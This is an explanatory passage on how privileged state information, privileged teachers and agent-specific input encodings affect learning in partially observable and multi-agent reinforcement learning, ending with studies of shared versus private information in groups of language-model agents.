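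For each action, the training program calculates

score = reward + value afterwards − value before,

and makes the action more likely if it scores better than the alternatives. If the values are correct, the average score is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the policy does on average.

A simulator usually supplies only the environment's part of the global state. This part includes where the parcel is, but not what a courier remembers.

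### What a look is worth

In the couriers' original parcel case, where looks are never wrong, a courier that always looks and then opens the correct door has an expected future reward of 9 before the look and 10 afterwards. The look itself has a reward of −1, so it scores −1 + 10 − 9 = 0. This is correct because the courier would have looked anyway.

Looking doesn't move the parcel, so it leaves the simulator's state unchanged. A critic whose only input is this state must give the same value V before and after the look, so it estimates the look's advantage as −1 + V − V = −1. During training, V settles at 9, the courier's average total reward, so the estimated advantage of opening the door is 10 − 9 = 1. The true advantage of both actions is 0, so the critic undervalues the look by 1 and overvalues opening the door by 1.

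The harm depends on how often the courier already looks. Suppose it looks with probability p and otherwise guesses, and always opens the correct door after looking. Its average total reward is 9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 4p, so V settles at that value. A guess scores 5 − (5 + 4p) = −4p on average, and a look still scores −1. Looking earns 4 more than guessing on average, but it scores higher only if p is above ¼. A courier that looks 10% of the time gets −1 for looking and an average of −0.4 for guessing, so training makes it look even less.

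### Why a state has no value of its own

Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that the problem is general. The value of a state s should be the average reward that the agent will collect from s onwards. Calculating it requires the probability of each action a in that state. But the agent chooses by its history h, so this probability has to be an average over the histories it might have:

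Pr(a | s) = Σₕ Pr(h | s) π(a; h)

Here π(a; h) is the probability that the policy picks action a after history h. The difficulty is Pr(h | s), the probability that an agent in state s has history h. A history of five steps can occur only at step five, so this probability depends on the time, which the state does not include. If the parcel is on the left, the probability that the courier has already looked is 0 at the first step and 1 at the second. Without a time, Pr(h | s) is undefined, so the value of the state is generally ill-defined.

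A critic network will still output a number, but its training target changes with each batch of data. Including the time step in the critic's input makes the values well-defined. However, Baisero and Amato point out that nobody has shown that these values are unbiased, and that the critic may generalise poorly across time steps. In a task of limited length, one can also average over all the times the agent is in the state, as V does for the couriers.

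Their second theorem is that using a state's value generally biases learning, even when that value is well-defined. In the standard theory, this kind of training uses the value of the agent's history, V(h). State values would be an acceptable substitute if their average, weighted by the agent's belief state, equalled V(h). Suppose a robot can survey a room by turning left four times or right four times. Both histories leave it with the same belief state, but its policy may respond to them differently and earn different rewards. The average of the state values is the same after both histories, so it can't equal both history values when they differ.

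The bias also affects agents without memory. In one of Baisero and Amato's examples, a hidden state is permanently "good" or "bad", with equal probability. The good state always produces the observation "good", and the bad state produces "good" or "bad" at random. The agent repeats its latest observation as its action and earns 1 whenever that action is "good". With a discount factor of 0.9, the good state is worth 10 and the bad state 5. After one observation of "good", the good state has a probability of ⅔, so the weighted average of the two state values is about 8.33. The correct value is 8.5, because the agent is certain to earn 1 on this step, while the bad state's value averages over both possible observations.

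The bias disappears if a memoryless agent's observation always reveals the whole state. Baisero and Amato argue that this was true of the 2017 robot experiments, where each image showed the entire workspace with nothing hidden. Those robots had to learn to interpret images but didn't need to look for anything.

### A critic with both inputs

Baisero and Amato's remedy is to give the critic the history as well as the state. The history determines how the agent will behave, and the state determines how the environment will respond. Together they have a well-defined value, V(h, s), and averaging it over the states that the history leaves possible gives

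V(h) = Σₛ Pr(s | h) V(h, s).

This is the ordinary rule for averaging in two stages. Suppose a courier is about to open the left door after one "left" report that is 85% reliable. V(h, s) is 10 if the parcel is there and 0 if it isn't, so its average is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 = 8.5, which is what the courier can expect. When looks are perfect, the critic can again give 9 before the look and 10 after it, so the look scores 0.

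Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs for each method. In one task, Heaven-Hell, an agent at a fork has to choose between two exits, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a penalty of 1. To find out which is which, it must first visit a priest at the end of a third corridor. Only agents trained with the history-state critic learned to solve either of the task's two versions. At the fork, that critic gave a higher value to an agent that had visited the priest than to one that had not, while the state critic gave both the same value.

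With the state critic, the agent failed completely in four of the eight tasks, progressed slowly towards an inferior policy in two, and got much worse partway through training in one. The state critic was competitive only in the remaining task. The history-state critic was the best or among the best in all eight. The authors chose tasks that require gathering and remembering information, so these results don't establish how badly a state critic usually performs.

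### Training a team together

For teams, researchers call this practice centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the designers can use the world state and every agent's observations, but afterwards each agent acts on its own history. The methods COMA and MADDPG helped popularise state-based critics, and later designers often treated the choice of critic as an engineering detail.

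*A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to teams. It uses a version of the tiger problem in which two agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. Opening the safe door together earns 20, opening the tiger's door together loses 50, and opening different doors loses 100. If both agents have heard the tiger on the right once, it is there with a probability of 97%, and listening again is worth about 13.9. The value of listening given only the tiger's location is about −16.2 for either door, because it also averages over moments when the agents have heard nothing or have heard conflicting sounds. Since both state values are about −16.2, no weighted average of them can equal 13.9.

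They also show that a state critic can make learning noisier. Suppose a barista has to serve tea or coffee without knowing which the customer wants, and earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. If both preferences are equally likely, serving tea has a history value of 0. Its state value is 1 when the customer wants tea and −1 when the customer wants coffee, which adds random variation to the training signal. Lyu and colleagues prove that whenever state values are unbiased, updates based on them vary at least as much as updates based on history values. A history-state critic is unbiased but also has this drawback.

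In experiments, the best critic depended on the task:

| Task | What good play requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-agent tiger problem | Listening, and remembering what one heard | History-state critic best, state critic clearly worst |
| Box pushing and cleaning | Estimating where teammates are | History-state critic best |
| Recycling | Estimating a teammate's battery level | All three critics led to the same inferior policy |
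| StarCraft battles | Reacting mainly to nearby units | State critic best in most scenarios |

In the StarCraft battles, an agent can't observe distant units, but those units rarely affect what it should do. Histories that lead to the same state therefore have similar values, so the bias is small. A compact state is also much easier to learn from than a long history full of outdated details. These battles were a standard benchmark, which may explain why the flaw attracted so little attention.

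In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2026) calls critics that use only the state unsound in partially observable problems. He considers history-state critics correct and says they often perform best, but he doesn't recommend one critic for every problem, because a critic that is correct in theory may be harder to train. Separate critics for each agent often perform about as well as a central one.

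Designers could also train one central policy for the whole team and then divide it among the agents. Dividing it is trivial if every agent observes the full state. Otherwise, the central policy may make one agent's action depend on what another has seen. For four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, Amato calculates that the number of possible sets of separate policies for ten-step histories has about 23.5 million digits. The number of central policies has about 2 × 10²⁸ digits, so agents acting only on their own observations could carry out almost none of them.

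### Reusing the agent's own memory

A history-state critic is computationally demanding because it needs its own network to summarise the history, in addition to the recurrent network that the actor usually has for compressing its history into a memory z. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that the second network is unnecessary because the critic can take the actor's memory and the state as input.

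The proof proceeds one step at a time. The agent's next action depends on its history only through its memory z. The next state depends on the current state and the action, the next observation depends on the next state, and the next memory depends on the old memory, the action and the observation. Therefore (s, z) determines the probabilities of everything that follows, and V(s, z) = V(s, h). This holds even if the memory has lost useful information, because the agent can't act on what it has forgotten.

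The agent's memory alone would not be enough for the critic, since two histories can leave the agent with the same memory in different states of the world. In distributed systems terms, the critic needs the global state (sₑ, s₁), which combines the environment's state sₑ with the agent's local state s₁, but the usual state critic gets only sₑ. A complete description of the world can be the right input for scoring an agent even though the agent could not use it to act.

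Louette and colleagues tested their critic on a simulated drone that has ten seconds to get within 20 centimetres of another drone. The pursuer has a 64-by-64-pixel camera, and its target often leaves the picture. One arena is open. The other has a wall with a gap in it, and the target can hide behind the wall. They trained each type of critic 20 times in each arena.

The memory-state critic matched or exceeded the history-state critic in both arenas and learned faster. It performed about as well as the state-only critic in the open arena and only marginally better in the arena with the wall. The history-state critic, despite being unbiased, did worse than the state-only critic in the open arena, probably because its second network was hard to train. A critic that received the state, the current observation and the previous action, but no memory, failed in both arenas.

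These results support the new critic as a version of the history-state critic that needs less computation, but they are weak evidence that the bias of a state-only critic matters in practice. The targets also followed fixed rules, and the proof does not directly cover an opponent that has its own memory and is still learning.

### Teachers who know too much

Designers can also use the simulator's state to build a teacher for the agent to imitate. In navigation, the teacher may be a program that calculates the shortest path from a complete map. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) showed what can go wrong when the learner has no such map. If the learner imitates as well as it can, its policy after each observation is the average of what the teacher does in all the states consistent with that observation.

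A teacher that knows where the parcel is will go straight to the correct door. This is the left door half the time and the right door the other half, so a courier that imitates the teacher without that knowledge will choose at random and average 5. The courier could have earned 9 by looking, but more demonstrations would not teach it to look, because the teacher never does.

Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's policy and the learner's the imitation gap. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first has a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code, which never changes, so the agent could learn it by trial and error. Of the other three, one has a reward of 2 and two have penalties of 2. The teacher knows which door has the larger reward and always opens it. A learner that imitates the teacher opens one of the last three doors at random and averages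 −⅔. Training it on rewards afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because it first has to unlearn what it was taught and then find the code by chance.

In another experiment, they trained agents with a limited range of vision to search a grid for a goal. Agents whose teacher had the same range learned to search almost as well as possible. Agents whose teacher could see even slightly farther did much worse, although the teachers who saw farthest did not always produce the worst results.

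Their remedy, ADVISOR, decides at each step how much the learner should imitate the teacher. It uses an auxiliary policy that receives the learner's observations and trains only by imitation. The learner imitates the teacher where the auxiliary policy can reproduce the teacher's choices, and learns mainly from rewards elsewhere. The weight on imitation is e^(−αd), where d measures the difference between the teacher's choice and the auxiliary policy's, and α is a setting. If the teacher always opens the correct door and the auxiliary policy chooses each of the two doors half the time, d is about 0.69, and with α = 4 the weight is 1/16. Once a courier has looked, the auxiliary policy can learn to match the teacher, and the weight rises towards 1. The courier can therefore learn from rewards that it should look, and from the teacher which door to open.

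On the problem with the doors, ADVISOR reached the best possible average of 1, compared with −0.59 for imitation and 0 for learning from rewards alone. On a more realistic task, reaching a given point in a simulated home, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 77% for imitation and 79% for learning from rewards alone. When the agent had to find a type of object, it succeeded 30% of the time, slightly less than the 32% for learning from rewards alone. In 2021, Andrew Warrington and colleagues instead trained the teacher together with the learner, so that the teacher would demonstrate behaviour the learner could usefully copy.

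### When the extra information helps

Despite these failures, training with privileged information has been very successful. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) cites its use in controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor, racing drones and driving in the video game Gran Turismo. Imitating a privileged teacher has also worked well for walking robots and self-driving cars. Researchers have only recently begun to explain these successes.

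Whether imitation works depends mainly on whether the learner can work out the state from its own observations. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, prove that imitation can be efficient in a class of problems where the learner can do this. If it takes the last L steps to identify the state, an agent with A actions that trains without the state may need a number of attempts that grows like A^L. With four actions and ten steps, A^L is about a million. Access to the state during training removes this exponential growth. For a broader class of problems where imitation can fail, the paper gives an efficient method whose critic uses the agent's belief state.

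Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, study the more common case in which the learner can nearly identify the state. They measure the learner's uncertainty as 1 minus the probability of its most likely state, on average. For a courier this is 0.5 before a perfect look and 0 afterwards. If rewards are scaled to total at most 1, a learner that draws a state from its beliefs and does what the teacher would do there loses at most twice the sum of these uncertainties over all steps. Imitation therefore loses little when the agent is almost always sure of the state. The guarantee is of little use for a courier that copies a teacher who never looks, because the courier's uncertainty stays at 0.5.

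They tested this on simulated walking and running bodies that had to act on their last three camera images. Adding random noise to the motors made the state harder to work out, and imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as the noise increased. The best teacher for a task isn't always one trained for exactly that task. Training the teacher with extra motor noise could make it easier to imitate and improve the learner's performance.

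Lambrechts and colleagues offer a different explanation for critics, based on aliasing. They compare a critic that receives only the agent's memory with one that also receives the state. Only the memory-only critic's error bound includes a term for the difference between what the full history implies about the world and what the memory implies. A courier that remembers only its latest report should therefore benefit more from training with a critic that sees the state than a courier that keeps a full count. The term is zero if the memory loses nothing relevant.

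The second critic may do worse on another error term, which comes from translating its values into changes to the policy. The proof also assumes linear approximations and a fixed rule for updating the agent's memory, whereas most agents learn that rule during training.

The critic doesn't need the whole state either. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that any signal that depends on the state can be added to the critic's input without biasing the updates. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or outperformed the full state. For the couriers, such a signal might be the parcel's side alone. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), there is still no detailed explanation of why learning a world model with privileged information works.

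It remains puzzling that the state helps a critic that already has the full history, since training calls for exactly V(h). Baisero (2025), in *Role of State in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, lists four possible explanations. The state may add useful information, serve as a ready-made summary of the history, help the agent explore by adding variation, or be easier to learn from early in training. To separate these explanations, Baisero proposes giving the critic a state drawn at random from the agent's belief state instead of the true state. If training went just as well, the benefit could not come from knowing the true state.

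## Experiments with agent-centred and map-like inputs

Once designers decide what information an agent will get, they must choose how to encode it. A courier's input could give the parcel's position in the building, such as "row 2, column 3", or its position relative to the courier, such as "one cell to your left". It could also describe the parcel by its role in what the courier is doing. Researchers have experimented with these encodings since the 1980s, mostly in games and simulations.

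### A penguin and a bee

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays the video game Pengo. The program controls a penguin, which can kill an enemy bee by kicking an ice cube into it. The cubes slide only horizontally or vertically, so a cube has to be in line with the bee before the penguin kicks it.

Pengi used descriptions such as "the-bee-I-am-chasing", which refers to different bees at different times. A conventional program would have given each object a permanent name, such as BEE-34. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) calls these descriptions deictic representations, after the linguists' term for expressions that point to things. The word "I" relates the bee to the agent, and "chasing" relates it to the agent's current project.

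Such descriptions are meant to merge situations. Chasing BEE-34 calls for the same moves as chasing BEE-35, so Pengi can treat them alike, just as courier 1 could merge the cells in each column of the storeroom. In one of Agre and Chapman's examples, no cube is in line with the bee. The penguin can kick one cube sideways until it hits a second cube and stops in line with the bee, then kick it at the bee. Pengi works out its next move afresh at every moment, without following a stored plan or building a model of the board.

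*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) describes a simpler demonstration, a program called Blockhead that copies a stack of lettered blocks. Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. Blockhead chose its actions with a circuit of only 152 logic gates. It kept track of five points in the image, such as the next block to copy and the top of the new stack, and ignored everything else. To dig out a block, it moved the blocks above it onto the table without recording which ones they were.

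These programs show that an agent can do well with very little description of its world, but Agre and Chapman chose the useful roles themselves. Chapman acknowledged that Pengi worked only in its own game, did not improve with practice, and could not handle some new situations. Blockhead's simulated vision read the blocks directly from the program's data, so it never had to recognise anything.

### When deictic descriptions made learning harder

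Many researchers expected deictic descriptions to help agents that learn, but nobody had tested this systematically until Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2002) did so in *Learning with Deictic Representation*. Their agents had to learn to pick up a green block that was under a red block. The larger of their two simulated worlds also contained a blue block as a distraction.

One agent received a full list of named blocks, with the colour and position of each. Two deictic agents each had a movable focus of attention and one extra marker. The "focused" agent received information mainly about the block in focus, and the "wide" agent about both marked blocks. The full list allowed about 10 billion inputs in the smaller world and 3 trillion in the larger one, though many of these could never occur. In both worlds, the focused agent had 512 possible inputs and the wide agent had 4,096.

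Finney and colleagues expected the deictic agents to gain an advantage as the world became more cluttered. But when the agents learned with neural networks, the agent with the full list did best in both worlds, and adding the blue block made the deictic agents perform much worse.

To find out why, the researchers measured how long agents took to reach the goal by acting at random. As they added more blue blocks, this time grew far faster for the focused agent than for the agent with the full list. The focused agent's task took more steps, but giving the other agent a longer task did not produce the same growth. Removing two of the focused agent's twelve actions also made little difference.

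The researchers attributed the problem to the focus. The focused agent could pick up a block only if the focus was on that block, but its input did not include the location of the focus. Each new block added places where the focus could be. The researchers then changed the actions so that "pick up" lifted the top block of whichever stack the focus was on. With this change, the deictic agents learned about as well as the agent with the full list in the smaller world, and slightly faster in the larger one. The researchers found this solution unsatisfying because it made the focus less important, and the focus had been the main attraction of the deictic approach.

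A second learning method, which built trees of the distinctions that helped to predict reward, had a different problem. These included distinctions between histories, and the trees grew to thousands of nodes, partly because many histories lead to the same situation. For example, an agent that looks up from the green block ends up looking at the same place as one that looks down, up and up again. The tree could put these histories on separate branches, and the agent would then have to learn the same thing on each. This is the reverse of aliasing, and it wastes experience instead of causing wrong actions.

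The experiment changed the description of the blocks, the amount of information and the available actions all at once, so it doesn't show that describing things by their role is harmful. The deictic agents did badly largely because they lacked information about where their own attention was.

### Two meanings of "own perspective"

An input can reflect an agent's own perspective in two ways. It can use a self-centred frame, which measures positions from the agent's body. It can also be agent-specific, which means it depends on where this agent is, what it has observed or what its goal is.

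A map with a "you are here" dot is agent-specific but does not use a self-centred frame. Suppose two couriers each get a map of the storeroom with north at the top and a dot at their own location. The shelves are in the same places on both maps because the coordinates are fixed to the room. But the dots are in different places, so the same rule can send the couriers in different directions. A designer could make each map more agent-specific by marking the courier's destination and showing only the parcels it has seen.

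An agent-centred view can leave out much of what is specific to an agent. If courier 2 stands where courier 1 stood a minute ago, it may get the same view, even though it has a different destination and different memories.

Converting a map with a dot into a self-centred frame is also easy. If the agent is at position p and a parcel is at position q, the map contains both positions, and subtracting p from q gives the parcel's relative position, q − p. The relative position alone does not reveal p or q. The agent can recover them only if it can also see something whose place on the map it knows, such as a wall. So if a self-centred frame works better than a complete map with a dot, it must be because the information is easier to learn from or use, since the map already contains all of it.

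The couriers' problem requires only agent-specific input, which a dot on a shared map can provide.

### What a self-centred frame adds

A self-centred frame can make learning easier because the same relative situation can occur in many places. In a room of nine by nine cells, a parcel can be one cell east of the agent in 72 different positions. Relative coordinates give the agent the same input in all of these positions, while room coordinates give it 72 different inputs, and it may have to learn what to do for many of them separately.

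In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested this in a simulated room of that size. Their agents learned to follow instructions to lift objects or put them on a bed. During training, they practised putting three of the ten objects on the bed, but only lifted the other seven. The test was to put those seven on the bed.

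Agents that saw the whole room from a fixed point above succeeded 40% of the time. Those with a five-by-five view centred on themselves succeeded 60% of the time, although they had done slightly worse in training. Those with a first-person view of a similar three-dimensional room succeeded 63% of the time.

The smaller view also hid part of the room, which might have forced the agents to develop better memories. To test this, Hill and colleagues used a self-centred view large enough to show the whole room at all times, and the success rate was 64%. The agents with the fixed view might also have had trouble because the objects they carried covered them up. Making the agent visible behind the object did not help, and the success rate was 38%.

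These two controls come close to comparing a map with a dot to a self-centred view that has the same information. The self-centred view still had a clear advantage. But each condition had only five agents, and their results varied considerably.

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, found the same advantage in a larger set of tests. Their agents received a list of objects with the type, position and velocity of each. One version of the list used screen coordinates. The other subtracted the position and velocity of a chosen object, the anchor, which in the Atari games was usually the player's character. If the character is at (1, 0) and a cauldron is at (1, 5), the cauldron's relative position is (0, 5), and it stays (0, 5) if both move, to (3, 4) and (3, 9).

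Across 13 Atari games, relative coordinates raised the average score of agents that used a transformer network from 0.54 to 1.10, where 1 is about human level. With a simpler network, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.77. A few games, such as Asterix, accounted for most of the difference between these two gains. When the researchers shifted the whole scene on the screen, the transformer agents with screen coordinates lost half their score, while those with relative coordinates lost almost none. Relative coordinates guarantee this stability because the subtraction that produces them cancels any shift that affects all objects equally.

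The researchers also tested different anchors in a simple game of tag, where an agent has to catch a moving target among distractors.

| Anchor | Average catches in 500 steps |
|---|---|
| The agent itself | 22.4 |
| The target | 20.7 |
| A fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| A distractor | 0.7 |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 |

Centring the input on the target worked almost as well as centring it on the agent. If we ignore rotation, either anchor directly gives the distance and direction between agent and target, which the agent needs for the chase. With a landmark at L as the anchor, the input gives p − L and q − L, and the network has to learn to subtract one from the other. For simulated table football, where the agent controls eleven figures, the researchers used the ball as the anchor. The agent with relative coordinates beat the one with absolute coordinates, which scored only 73 of the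 50,000 goals.

The benefit therefore came from centring the frame on something important to the task, which need not be the agent. Derstroff and colleagues chose each anchor by hand, assumed perfect detection of objects, and tested only in two-dimensional simulations. They expect relative coordinates to help less when absolute positions matter. For example, a courier that has to reach a depot at a fixed place would need the depot or some landmark in its input.

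Experiments with robots have found a similar trade-off. In 2022, Kyle Hsu and colleagues compared a camera on a robot's hand with a fixed camera that viewed the scene from outside. Robots with the hand camera learned faster and coped better with unfamiliar conditions, provided that the camera could see enough to do the task. When it couldn't, the robots needed the outside view to learn, even though adding it made them cope less well with unfamiliar conditions. *Deictic Image Maps* (2018) describes possible robot motions by patches of an image. Because each patch shows only part of the scene, the method responds poorly to anything important outside it.

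### Agent-specific inputs in teams

In *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Shang, Espeholt and colleagues used maps with markers to train teams in simulated football. Every player received a map of the whole pitch with four layers, showing its own team, the opponents, the ball and the player itself. Teammates all used the same network, and their maps differed only in the layer showing the player itself. In another game, each agent saw the same picture but with itself in blue and the others in red.

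The researchers also gave the players a prediction task to help them learn. In one version, each player predicted its own next position, and in the other, it predicted which positions would be occupied, but not by which player. Players that predicted their own positions played clearly better. However, the second task may simply have been too hard, because it required predictions about every player at once. The comparison used one type of opponent and three training runs per method.

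A critic can also benefit from agent-specific information. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compared four inputs for the critic in StarCraft battles. Joining all the agents' observations worked badly, especially for large teams. The game's common world state worked better but did poorly on harder maps. Adding the agent's own observation to that state gave strong results, and removing the duplicated information improved them further on a few maps.

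The game's world state gave each unit's distance from the centre of the map. It left out which agent the critic was evaluating, what that agent could do next, and how far it was from the other units. Since the whole team shared one reward, the critic predicted the same reward whichever agent it was evaluating. The added observation may have helped by supplying the missing information, or by giving the network distances it would otherwise have had to calculate, but the experiment does not show which.

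Critics that received only the agent's own observation did about as well on most maps, so the results don't show that a critic always needs the world state. One exception was a battle of 27 marines against 30, where teams trained with these critics won 70% of the time, compared with 94% for the best combined input.

In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own. Yu and colleagues gave one critic the player's own cards as well. This made no real difference with two players, whose average scores were 23.9 with the extra cards and 24.0 without. With five players, the scores were 23.0 and 20.8. In all these comparisons, the acting agent still had only its own observations, so the results concern what helps during training. (A critic that lacks the agent's history can also be biased.)

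In these games, the whole team had one goal. *CM3* (Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020) studied teams whose members had different goals, such as cars that had to cross into each other's lanes. Each agent's policy received the agent's own observation and goal, and the other agents did not know that goal. During training, however, the agents learned to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. A car's goal therefore specified its part of a shared task, and the car was still trained to promote the others' success as well as its own.

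Their method, CM3, trains one agent alone to reach its goals and then adds the others. In the second stage, it estimates how each agent's action affects each agent's goal, which gives four action-goal pairs for two cars. This helps a car learn to give way when doing so delays it slightly but lets the other car through.

CM3 learned significantly faster than two existing methods in all five test environments, and faster than a third method in four of them. These results support the training method, but they don't test whether agents need private goals, because Yang and colleagues built such goals into the problem.

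### Inputs from the agent's own past

An input can also be specific to an agent because of what the agent has already done. In *Agent-State Construction with Auxiliary Inputs*, Tao, White and Machado (2022) describe a boat that travels between three places and collects lobsters from pots at two of them. Emptied pots refill at random times. The boat always observes its position, but it can see whether a pot is full only when it is at that pot. At the third place, a boat that has just emptied both pots has the same observation as one that emptied them long ago. The first boat may do better to wait, while the second should probably go back to the pots.

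One remedy is to give the boat a fading trace of its past as an extra input:

Mₜ = λMₜ₋₁ + g(oₜ, aₜ)

Here g turns the latest observation and action into numbers, and λ, which is below 1, sets how fast older entries fade. If λ is 0.9, an event that added 1 to the trace still contributes 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten, so the trace shows roughly how long ago the boat last emptied each pot. It takes little memory and can be computed without a model of how pots refill.

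More usually, an agent is given its last few observations, which preserves more detail but covers less time. With four observations, the boat would have no record of a pot it emptied ten steps ago. Tao and colleagues found that extra inputs such as traces helped agents distinguish situations they would otherwise have confused. Traces could also improve recurrent networks' performance.

Designers of real systems have used similar inputs. A curling robot received the errors of its previous throws, which helped it adjust to changes in the ice. Such inputs have to suit the task, so the designer must know what the agent is likely to need. They are specific to the agent, but they don't require a self-centred frame. The boat's position, for example, is a label that would mean the same to any other boat.

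### Maps in rodent brains

The brains of rats and mice have both map-like and self-centred codes. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat hippocampus, now called place cells, that fire mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. In 2005, a group led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in a neighbouring region, the entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor.

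Researchers often describe place cells as a map, but their activity also marks the rat's own location on it. If two rats are in different corners of the same box, different place cells will be active in each. The code is therefore specific to the agent, even though it does not measure positions from the rat's body.

Other cells do use a self-centred frame. In 2018, Cheng Wang, James Knierim and colleagues reported that cells in one part of the rat entorhinal cortex respond to the direction of an object or boundary relative to the animal. Cells in the part that contains grid cells mostly had map-like responses.

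Some of the map-like codes also change with the animal's goals. In 2019, Charlotte Boccara and colleagues trained rats to find food hidden at new locations on a large board. As the rats learned these locations, the places where some grid cells fired moved towards the food. In 2022, Jake Ormond and O'Keefe recorded place cells while rats crossed a maze of raised platforms to reach a goal. Many cells fired most strongly when the rat headed towards a particular point. These points tended to be near the goal and moved when the researchers moved the goal.

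Two rats with different goals could therefore have somewhat different maps of the same room. This differs from the designs in which the goal is a separate input and doesn't change the common world model. But both experiments recorded cells without altering their activity, so they don't show whether the changes help the rats choose where to go.

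## Separate and shared memory in groups of language-model agents

Designers of language-model agents must choose which memories the agents share, a choice that doesn't arise for two rats in one box because their brains are separate. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and it normally keeps nothing from one response to the next. The agent's state is therefore the text in the model's prompt, which may include instructions, the conversation so far, and notes fetched by a memory program. Agents in a group are often copies of one model, so they follow the same policy. Apart from chance in the choice of words, they can act differently only if their prompts differ.

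Designers can let all the agents read one common record, give each agent a separate memory, or combine the two.

### A buyer and a seller

Suppose one agent is buying a chair from another. The buyer will pay at most 80, and the seller will accept no less than 60. At a price of p, the buyer gains 80 − p and the seller gains p − 60, so any deal between these limits gives them a combined gain of 20.

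If each agent's limit is stored only in its own memory, like a private type in Harsanyi's theory, each has to guess the other's. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90, and can make only one offer. An offer of p in that range succeeds with probability (p − 50) ÷ 40, so the buyer's expected gain is (80 − p)(p − 50) ÷ 40, which is highest at p = 65. This seller accepts. But the buyer would also have offered 65 to a seller with a minimum of 70, and the sale would have failed even though both agents would have gained from a price of 75.

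If one record contains both limits, the buyer and seller no longer have to guess each other's. A buyer who reads it can offer 60, the seller's minimum, and a seller who reads it can ask for 80, the buyer's maximum. A single model writing both parts can settle on 70 in its first line. The task changes from finding out whether a deal is possible to dividing a known surplus of 20. A combined design would keep the original task by putting the chair's description and the offers so far in the common record, and each limit in its owner's memory.

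### One model writing both parts

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much this difference matters. They used 90 social situations, such as bargaining over a purchase or looking for a mutual friend at a party, in which two characters each had a private goal. In "script" mode, one model saw both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation. In "agents" mode, two separate agents took turns speaking, and each saw only its own character's goal and secrets. In "mindreaders" mode, the agents were still separate, but each also saw the other character's goal and secrets.

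Another model, GPT-4, scored how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10.

| Mode | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Mindreaders | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Agents | 6.95 | 7.49 |

Zhou and colleagues call the scripts' success misleading because the model used information that a real participant would lack. In the search for a mutual friend, the scripted characters seemed to guess the name almost at once. It first came up 13% of the way through their conversations on average, compared with 39% for separate agents. In the bargaining task, 94% of scripts ended in a sale, compared with 30% of conversations between separate agents, who tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

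Private information explains only part of the gap in scores. Showing the agents each other's private information closed about nine-tenths of the gap for Mixtral but only a third for GPT-3.5. The rest must come from other differences between the modes, such as writing a whole conversation at once instead of replying turn by turn.

The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on scripted conversations and then had it play single characters. It closed a sale 93% of the time, which they attribute to an agreeable style rather than better bargaining. It barely improved at finding mutual friends, because it had learned from the scripts to name a friend early but lacked the information that made this work there. The courier that imitated a teacher who already knew where the parcel was had the same problem.

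GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are old models, so these scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The closest recent study is *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight newer models on legal, financial, medical and programming problems. For each problem, the researchers looked for a minimal set of facts that together determined the answer. One model with all the facts succeeded 22.9 percentage points more often than a team whose members each had one fact. Unlike Zhou's characters, the team members all shared a goal, so dividing the facts can reduce success even when no member has a reason to hide them.

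### Facts divided among a team

Psychologists have studied this problem in human groups since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced what researchers now call hidden profile tasks. In these tasks, the facts everyone has favour a wrong choice, and the facts that reveal the right one are divided among the members. Li, Naito and Shirado built 65 such tasks for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025).

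In one of them, four agents have to choose where to send evacuees. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
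- A fire is blocking the supply truck.

None of these facts rules out a destination by itself. The facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the facts about the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which evacuees can still reach by road.

Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.1% for groups with the facts divided among their members, even after discussion. Human groups have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, 60.4% of people with all the facts chose correctly, compared with 38.5% of people who had a discussion with the facts divided among them. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 73.3% and 23.3%.

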